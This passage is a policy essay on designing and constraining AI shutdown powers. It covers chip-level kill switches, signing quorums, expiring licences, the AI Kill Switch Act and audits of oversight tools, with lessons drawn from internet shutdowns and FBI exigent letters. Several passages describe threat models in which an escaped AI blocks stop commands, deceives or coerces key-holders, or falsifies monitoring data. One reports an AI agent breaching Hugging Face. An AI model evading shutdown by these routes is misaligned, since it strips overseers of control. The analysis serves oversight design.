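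Petrie and colleagues recognise that compulsory updates could be used to impose steadily more intrusive rules, and they suggest several restraints. Each update would need signatures from a quorum of authorised parties, perhaps under an international agreement. Legislatures would set legal or even constitutional limits on the rules. The design would be public, and the chip would send nothing out without its owner's knowledge. Owners could always return to a permanently approved basic version, which might limit only how many chips work together.

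The right to return to the basic version is the most valuable of these, because it protects owners even if every signatory agrees to a bad rule. But it protects a university better than a leading AI developer, which needs very large clusters and would have to accept the new rules to keep them. It also weakens the control in a real emergency, since the owner of a dangerous system that fits within the basic limit could escape a new rule by returning to the basic version.

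A more serious weakness of the quorum is that, under the 2024 proposal, each update can change who may approve the next one and how many votes it needs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also allows this. If an update needs three signatures out of five, three parties could sign one that lets a single party act alone from then on. A designer could prevent this by writing the voting rule into memory that no update can alter, or by requiring all five signatures and a six-month delay to change it. The 2025 design would allow the stricter vote because it can require different approvals for different types of update.

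Petrie and colleagues also argue that a determined government could achieve similar control by crude means, such as letting only licensed cloud providers buy AI chips and ordering them to monitor their customers. That's true, but the government would have to recruit the providers and keep them obedient. Building the controls into the chips removes much of that accidental friction.

### How internet shutdowns spread

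Government internet shutdowns show that a stopping power can come to be used often if it is easy to use. Governments needed no special switch because they could order phone and internet companies, which depend on government licences, to disconnect their customers. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) describes how shutdowns went from a rare measure to a routine response to political tension.

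*KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, by the digital-rights group Access Now and its partners, counts 289 shutdowns in 2023, 304 in 2024 and 313 in 2025, when they took place in 52 countries. TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* lists the main triggers in an earlier count of 296 for 2024: armed conflict (103), protests (74), school and other exams (16) and elections (12). Governments cut the internet during exams to stop cheating, and some in the Middle East and North Africa were still doing so in 2026, according to Access Now's *#NoExamShutdown* (2026). The totals are a rough measure, since a brief local cut counts the same as a national one that lasts for months.

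India tried to contain internet shutdowns with a review procedure. Rules issued in 2017 allowed them only in a public emergency or for public safety. A senior official had to give written reasons for each order, and a committee had to review it within five working days. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that governments must publish these orders and may not suspend the internet indefinitely. Later that year the government limited each order to 15 days.

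These rules did not confine shutdowns to emergencies. In September 2021 officials in Rajasthan cut mobile internet in several districts during an exam for would-be teachers. In Kashmir, the government cut connections in August 2019 and officials kept issuing new orders, so fast mobile internet did not return until February 2021. A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that neither responsible ministry kept records of shutdowns, so nobody in the national government could say how often officials used the power or whether it worked.

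India's yearly count of internet shutdowns was 84 in 2022, 116 in 2023 and 84 in 2024. Despite a decline, India still ranked second in the world in October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026), and officials had recently cut the internet in parts of Delhi during a protest over the electoral roll. The rules may have shortened some shutdowns or prevented others, but we can't tell from the counts because they also depend on how much unrest there was. Two faults in the procedure are clearer. The reviewers were senior civil servants, much like the officials who issued the orders, and the official who ordered one shutdown could simply order the next.

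### The arithmetic of a quorum

A quorum can make a shutdown harder to misuse without making it much slower. Suppose five people hold keys, and the chips obey a stop command only if at least three of the holders sign it. In an emergency, each holder is reachable in time with probability 0.9. When someone seeks an improper stop, each holder is wrongly persuaded with probability 0.1. If the holders act independently, the chance that at least three are reachable is 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or 99.1 per cent. The same method gives a 0.9 per cent chance that at least three are wrongly persuaded.

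| Signatures needed | Holders can act in an emergency | An improper stop succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five signatures looks like a good compromise. Requiring all five would make misuse almost impossible, but the holders would fail to act in four emergencies out of ten. The table slightly overstates how often each rule works in an emergency, because a holder who can be reached may doubt the evidence. If each reachable holder agrees to a justified stop only 80 per cent of the time, a three-signature rule works in 86 per cent of emergencies.

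The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose each holder still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly persuaded, but half of that chance comes from something that affects all five at once, such as a forged intelligence report or a call from the president. An improper stop then succeeds 5.1 per cent of the time under the three-signature rule, about six times as often as before. Requiring all five signatures only lowers this to 5 per cent, because the shared cause affects every holder. A shared failure, such as a telephone outage, would similarly reduce the holders' ability to respond in an emergency.

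An AI system could be the shared cause. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system might persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or hide the problem from them with false monitoring data. Five holders who all read the same dashboard therefore provide much less protection than the table suggests. Holders should work for different organisations and get their information from separate sources, and at least one should be able to inspect the machines in person.

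### When no signal arrives

The designer must also decide what a chip does when it receives no signal. A chip with remote disabling keeps running until it receives a stop command, while one with an expiring licence stops unless it receives a renewal.

An escaped AI system could defeat remote disabling by blocking the command. Blocking messages wouldn't help it if its chips ran on expiring licences, because the chips would stop without a renewal. But this method is slow. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of the interval between compulsory updates. If licences lasted that long and their expiry dates were evenly spread, it would take about six weeks for half the chips to stop after officials refused further renewals.

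Daily renewal would make deliberate stops faster but would also cause accidental ones. With the probabilities in the table, requiring three of five holders to sign each renewal would lead to failures on about three days a year, and requiring all five would lead to failures on about 150. Letting each licence last a week, while the holders try to renew it every day, would almost eliminate these failures, but a deliberate stop could then take up to a week.

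The more signatures a licence renewal requires, the easier it is to stop the chips. If all five holders must sign, any one of them can shut everything down by refusing. A government with that veto could bargain at every renewal, as officials can with a business licence that expires each year.

A shutdown that someone may order by mistake should be reversible. A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, includes an extreme, irreversible option in which a small incendiary charge would destroy the chip if the device lost power. This would stop a thief from disabling the tamper sensors by cutting their power, but without a reliable battery, an ordinary power failure could ruin a data centre.

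The choice can depend on what the chips do. A developer that regularly saves its progress loses little if a training run stops for a day, so expiring licences are tolerable for very large training clusters. Chips that run hospital or emergency services should keep working until somebody deliberately stops them.

### Short stops that lapse

A designer can set different quorums for stops of different lengths. A short stop can be easy to order if a longer one needs more approvals and every stop ends automatically. Officials can then use the first day to gather the evidence and people needed for a slower decision. The numbers below are illustrative.

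| Stage | Who must agree | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| Short stop | Two of five key-holders | 24 hours |
| Extension | Four of five, after seeing written evidence | 7 more days |
| Further extension | A judge, after hearing the company | 30 days at a time |

In the earlier model, two holders would be unable to act in about one emergency in 2,200, compared with one in 117 for three holders. Attempts at an improper short stop succeed more often with two holders, 8.1 per cent of the time instead of 0.9 per cent, but the stop lasts only a day. Including the rare improper extension, each attempt at misuse causes an average of about two hours of lost service. If three holders could order a stop with no time limit, and an improper one lasted 18 days like Anthropic's, the average loss would be 3.7 hours. The staged design therefore fails in fewer emergencies and loses less service to misuse.

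Getting four signatures is also easier over a day than in the first few minutes. If each of the five holders has a 99 per cent chance of being reachable within 24 hours, at least four will be reachable 99.9 per cent of the time. Someone who pressured all five at once could still obtain both the short stop and the extension, so a judge decides the last stage.

The time limits need protection from repeated orders like those that kept Kashmir's connections slow. Otherwise, two holders could order a new 24-hour stop every day for a year. The chips could enforce a total, such as 48 hours of short stops in any 90 days, and the law could require new evidence for a second stop. Internet shutdowns suggest that an end date is worth having even if orders can be repeated. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Deliberately forgotten*, report that the number of indefinite shutdowns is growing every year.

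If a shutdown order lapses automatically, a harmful system could restart because officials missed a deadline. But the lapse ends only the government's order, so a responsible company can keep the system off. If the company is unwilling or has lost control, the judge can hear the case before the eight days run out, or the system can restart with its internet access still blocked. The initial shutdown can also be narrow. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account.

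Under these rules, the government could still have stopped Fable and Mythos on the evening of 12 June. A day later it would have had to put its evidence in writing. If the flaw was as serious as Sacks said, the government could probably have won an extension, and if Anthropic's account was right, the models would have been available again the next evening.

### The bill before Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act is the main American attempt to put a shutdown power into law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in committee in late November and that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress meets in January.

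The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires companies that sell access to the largest AI models to be able to shut those models down. The secretary of homeland security can order a shutdown after a serious incident, but must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence beforehand, keep the action proportionate, and report it to Congress. A company that defies the order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day.

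The order has no end date. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the shutdown continues in the meantime, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, that counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Delay therefore favours the government. Making the order lapse if the secretary doesn't answer would restrain the official without slowing the initial shutdown.

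Two other clauses leave room for mission creep. Each year the secretary must update, by regulation, the definitions of the companies and systems covered, so the power can spread without a vote in Congress. Companies must also be able to suspend any user whom the secretary identifies as likely to break a law or the company's terms of service. A shutdown order still requires a serious incident, but this clause would create a tool for cutting off individual users for reasons far removed from a runaway AI. Congress could remove the clause without weakening the emergency power.

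The bill may also not cover the kind of event that prompted it. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers models offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. Extending the bill to internal models would be reasonable, but Congress should decide that openly instead of leaving it to a yearly update.

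### Whether to build a switch at all

Nvidia opposes any kill switch in its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such a switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control, and that hackers and hostile governments would try to take it over. He contrasted it with software for wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can turn off, but the security argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives. Intruders in Athens and the United States have already taken over systems built for lawful interception.

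An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), also objects to the bill, although the bill does not put a switch in any chip. Critics can fairly say that a central way to stop widely used AI systems would be a tempting target. If hospitals and power companies depend on those systems, an attacker who triggered the shutdown could cause the kind of emergency it was meant to end.

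Supporters reply that having no switch is also dangerous. A press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, quotes one supporter as saying that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, points out that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days during the Hugging Face incident. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, adds that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to persuade the right people to stop it. Even Anthropic, while protesting against the June order, said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

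These arguments support a switch operated by the developer or the data centre much more than one built into every chip. Companies already control the machines that run their models, so requiring them to be able to shut those machines down, and to practise doing so, adds little for an intruder to steal. A remote switch in the chips would help most when a company refuses to act or has lost control, but anyone who stole enough keys could turn off data centres in many countries at once. Giving each data centre its own set of keys would limit the damage from a theft. Officials would then need a separate command for each site, which would be manageable for a dangerous system running in three data centres but much too slow for one that had spread to three thousand.

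## Testing whether the limits hold

A data centre can test its shutdown switch by rehearsing a shutdown. It is harder to check whether officials use an oversight tool only for its purpose, because anyone who misuses it has a reason to make the log entry look ordinary. An overseer therefore needs a description of ordinary use written before the first log entry.

### What to record before launch

Before launch, the designers should write down who will use the tool and why, how many uses they expect, and what share of uses should produce a result. They also have to define what counts as a result, such as a search that contributes to an open inquiry. Without these figures, officials can later describe any level of use as normal.

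Suppose a regulator expects its staff to search a register of AI training runs 200 times a month, with 60 per cent of searches helping an inquiry. A year later, staff still run 200 searches a month, but only 49 per cent help. If proper searches still help 60 per cent of the time and improper ones 5 per cent, the improper share q satisfies 0.60(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.49, so q is 20 per cent. Chance would rarely produce such a drop, but harder cases or inexperienced staff could, so the overseer still has to read some of the searches.

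Agencies don't always write such things down, even when the law requires it. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2023), which audits the US Department of Homeland Security, found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location records without following a rule that requires an approved privacy assessment first. The department's privacy office had also failed to enforce its own policies, according to a passage quoted in EPIC's *DHS OIG* (2023). A designer can make the rule harder to ignore by building the software so that no user accounts can be opened until an outside auditor has received the document.

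### How many searches to check

If a share p of all searches is improper, an auditor who checks n of them at random will find at least one improper search with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When one search in 1,000 is improper, an auditor who checks 1,000 searches has only a 63 per cent chance of finding any improper ones.

| Share of searches that are improper | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
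|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a proportion p of searches are improper, an auditor needs to check roughly 3/p random searches to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. An auditor who checks 300 and finds nothing wrong can therefore be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of all searches are improper. In a system with a million searches a year, that could still mean about 10,000 improper searches.

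In a small system, each check covers a larger share of the searches. If five of 5,000 searches are improper, checking 1,000 at random gives a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 2,250 checks, so it may make more sense to read all 5,000, as Justice Department lawyers did with the FBI's searches for Americans.

Auditors can also focus on searches where misuse is more likely. Suppose 5 per cent of searches have a warning sign, such as a missing case number, and this group contains half of the improper searches. If 0.1 per cent of searches are improper overall, the rate in the group is 1 per cent, so 299 random checks within it give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one improper search. Flock's audit tool also directs attention to unusual searches. But some checks should remain random across all searches, because an auditor who reads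 only flagged searches will miss misuse that has no warning sign.

Targeted checks can find problems in a small sample. In *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, Fine (2010) told Congress about a review of 37 applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, all related to phone numbers whose records the FBI had sought informally. The reviewers found five misstatements in four sworn declarations. Because they had chosen applications likely to contain errors, the result can't be used to estimate the error rate in other applications.

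### Whether the checker would notice

The figures in the table are correct only if auditors recognise every improper search they check. If they recognise only half, 1,000 checks at p = 0.1 per cent have a 39 per cent chance of finding one, instead of 63 per cent, and reaching a 95 per cent chance takes almost 6,000 checks. Auditors will also suspect some innocent users. If they wrongly flag 1 per cent of proper searches, 1,000 checks will produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

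An overseer can make up improper requests to test how often reviewers notice misuse. The overseer submits each request through an ordinary account, perhaps citing a real but closed case, and sees whether anyone objects. A reliable estimate takes many tests, because reviewers who catch 20 out of 20 planted requests could still be missing up to 14 per cent of such requests, at 95 per cent confidence.

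The tests should use invented people and companies, so that nobody's real records come up. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which requests are tests. Some planted requests should be unusual but proper, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. In a shutdown system, the overseer must also make sure a planted command cannot reach the chips.

Planted applications can test a licensing office too. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a fictitious company and obtained a real licence for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 28 days. They withdrew a similar application to a state regulator after it said it would inspect the premises. The test showed that the commission's procedure was weak and that an inspection would have stopped a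 fraudulent applicant.

### When approvers say yes to everything

A low refusal rate, like that for American wiretap applications, can't show whether approvers read what they approve. The rate at which they amend requests is more informative, since an approver who shortens a date range or removes a name has presumably read the request.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused only 11 of nearly 34,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In October 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that 24.4 per cent of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. The refusal rate did not count these changes. Changes can be trivial, however, so the system should keep each request as first submitted, and auditors should compare some of the originals with the approved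 versions.

Comparing approvers can reveal who has stopped reading the requests. Suppose most of them refuse or amend 5 per cent of requests. A careful approver would still approve 60 in a row unchanged about 4.6 per cent of the time, so one such run is unremarkable in an office of twenty approvers. A run of 200 would happen by chance about once in 28,000 times. The comparison works only if the software assigns requests at random. If staff can choose their approver, they will take their weakest requests to the most lenient one.

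### When every request is an emergency

Most approval rules let users act first in an emergency and get approval later. The FBI's "exigent letters" show how such an exception can replace the rule. The FBI could normally get phone records with a national security letter, which needs a lawyer's review and the signature of one of a few senior officials, but no judge. After the September 11 attacks, agents in New York began sending a phone company letters that promised a subpoena later. The practice then moved to a unit at headquarters.

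Fine reported that this unit issued at least 722 exigent letters between March 2003 and November 2006, asking for records on more than 2,000 phone numbers. The unit averaged 16 letters a month. Many of the letters concerned no emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested the subpoena that the letter mentioned.

Agents eventually found even the letters too much trouble. Employees of three phone companies worked inside the unit's offices, and agents asked them for records by email, by phone or on post-it notes. These requests covered at least 3,500 phone numbers. Sometimes the phone companies' employees wrote the exigent letters themselves for the FBI to sign, or let agents read the records off their screens. One senior official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". Phone companies are a useful check on wiretaps because they are independent, but these employees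 had become part of the FBI's team.

FBI staff excused the letters by telling investigators that they thought someone else had approved them, that they had inherited the practice, or that the companies accepted the letters. An assistant director said "there was never a timeout period to any of this" in which to check compliance, according to Criminal Legal News' *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010). FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 but let it continue. Starting in 2006, the bureau issued 11 "blanket" letters to cover past requests, although the law did not allow retroactive approval.

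An overseer could have noticed the problem early by counting emergencies. If a unit expects two a month, eight or more in one month should happen by chance only about once in 900 months. Overdue approvals are an even better sign, because nobody has to judge whether an emergency was real. The system can give each emergency request a deadline for approval and report every missed deadline to the overseer.

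The system could also delete the records if approval doesn't arrive within, say, 72 hours, giving staff a reason to finish the paperwork. Without such a rule, one set of reporters' phone records stayed in an FBI database for over three years. After the inspector general's first report in March 2007, the FBI stopped using exigent letters and moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices. It eventually deleted the records for nearly 20 per cent of the phone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

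### When users get the data elsewhere

Displacement is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the tool's log. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a phone's location history from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar information, much of it collected through apps and online advertising, and an agency can buy it without asking a judge. The DHS Office of Inspector General's report covered Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Secret Service.

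The FBI buys data too. FedScoop (2026) reports that when Senator Ron Wyden asked FBI director Kash Patel to commit to not buying Americans' location data, Patel replied under oath that the bureau does "purchase commercially available information". The Washington Times (2026) describes this as a reversal of what his predecessor told Congress in 2023. The National Security Agency had a policy against buying Americans' location data, but Wyden complained in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights* (2026) that the nominee to lead the agency would not commit to keeping it.

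*FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (Ban the Cams, 2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton defends the purchases, arguing that the FBI should be able to use commercially available data. Detectives, unlike advertisers, can arrest people, which is a reason to restrict what they buy even if it does seem odd to deny them data that an advertiser can buy. If agencies can buy what they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, the warrant requirement limits only agencies that can't afford the data.

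The law in 2026 still leaves this route open. In June the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, when they acquire a person's location history from Google. Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, notes that the 6–3 decision did not ban such access. The police had used a warrant rather than buying the data, so the court did not have to decide whether purchases need one. The House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict purchases in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Wyden and Senator Mike Lee have since introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require warrants.

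Public reporting is also uneven. The intelligence agencies published their first report on the data they buy in September 2026, with some figures on spending and sensitive data. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) wants Congress to require the same reporting from federal law enforcement.

An overseer can detect displacement by reading purchasing contracts and tracing the evidence in case files back to its source. Suppose a new approval step cuts searches of an official location database from 1,000 a month to 400. If 30 of every 100 case files contain location evidence both before and after the change, investigators are probably getting some of it elsewhere. The other source may be inside the same system, like the FBI's uncounted filter. If an AI regulator's staff need a judge's approval to learn a cloud customer's name, the regulator should require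 the same approval before they buy that information from a market-research firm.

### When proper uses don't happen

A search log doesn't record the searches that staff decided not to run, so a reviewer has to start from the cases. The reviewer can take 100 closed inquiries, decide without seeing the log which ones called for a search, and then check whether anyone ran it. If 60 called for a search and staff ran none in 15 of those, they missed a quarter of the inquiries that needed one. The reviewer should do the same for inquiries from before the friction was added, since staff probably missed some then too. FBI officials who feared that agents were skipping useful searches had no such comparison to test their concern.

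A trial can show whether friction reduces searches and whether the searches it prevents would have been useful. Suppose a trial randomly assigns similar offices a long or a short approval form. The long-form offices run 400 searches, of which 200 help an inquiry, and the short-form offices run 600, of which 290 help. Of the 200 extra searches, 90 helped, so the long form was preventing searches almost as likely to help as those it allowed. If only 210 of the 600 had helped, just 10 of the extra searches would have been useful, and the long form would have been preventing mostly useless ones.

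The software can also count requests that users begin and then abandon. Some of these users will have realised that they had no good reason to search, which is what the form is for. Others will have given up because the form was too long. A short anonymous survey could distinguish between these reasons, and waiting times would show whether the form or the approver causes the delay.

### Measuring a whole country's surveillance

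Even if every tool stays within its limits, the combined surveillance may be greater than anyone intended. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that legislators considering new data retention must take existing data collections into account. The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel developed this into the idea of a total surveillance account, but most of the later discussion concerned what the law allowed rather than how often agencies used their powers.

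Ralf Poscher and Michael Kilchling, of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, proposed a "surveillance barometer" that would measure both. Their chapter in *Privatsphäre* (Straub, 2023) shows why it matters how often a power is used. German authorities' queries about bank accounts rose from an average of 290 a day in 2005 to 3,758 in 2018. Police hacking of suspects' computers gets far more public attention, but it is so rare that the average person's risk is close to zero.

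*How to Design a Surveillance Barometer* explains the calculation. Researchers give each legal power a severity score, S, based on nine factors such as how private the data are and how secretly officials collect them. They also give it a safeguard score, M, based on nine other factors, including approval, deletion and outside control. Both scores run up to 10, and the intensity of the power is S − S × (0.15 × M/10). They then convert the number of uses into a score from 1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale and multiply it by the intensity. For example, a very intrusive but rare power might score 7 × 1 = 7, while a milder power in constant use might score 4 × 9 = 36.

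Safeguards count for little in the formula, reducing a power's intensity by at most 15 per cent. If S is 6, raising the safeguard score, M, from 2 to 8 lowers the intensity only from 5.82 to 5.28. The researchers chose this limit so that a secret search of someone's computer, however well controlled, would not score the same as a routine query. But adding a good approval step would barely change the result unless it also reduced the number of uses. External control and record-keeping each make up 2.5 per cent of the safeguard score.

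Poscher, Kilchling and colleagues presented their plan for a periodic surveillance barometer to the German parliament in *Konzept für ein periodisches Überwachungsbarometer*, and the coalition that took office in 2021 adopted the idea of a surveillance account. The federal government gave the institute the contract in early 2024. According to *Schlagwort*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the states' interior ministers rejected the exercise before there were any results.

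The study, published in May 2025, assessed more than 3,200 powers. But Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany’s security laws?* (2025) says that most authorities could not provide reliable figures on how often they used these powers. heise online's *Monitoring* adds that the intelligence services refused to give any figures, citing secrecy. It also says that the next coalition's agreement did not mention continuing the project.

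The institute continued anyway, and in May 2026 it launched a public website that lets people look up 5,256 powers by state and area of life, according to the Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency*. The institute plans to add intensity scores next, then figures on actual use once the authorities keep better records.

Some of the missing figures would have been easy to collect. *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer* reports that German authorities had deliberately turned off automatic record-keeping in some police software, partly to prevent unlawful monitoring of officers' performance. That concern is legitimate, but monthly totals for each legal power don't have to identify any officer. heise online notes that since 2021, police in Saarland have had to state the legal basis for each measure when they apply for it. An AI oversight tool could require the same entry from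 its first day, which would be much easier than reconstructing the figures from old files.
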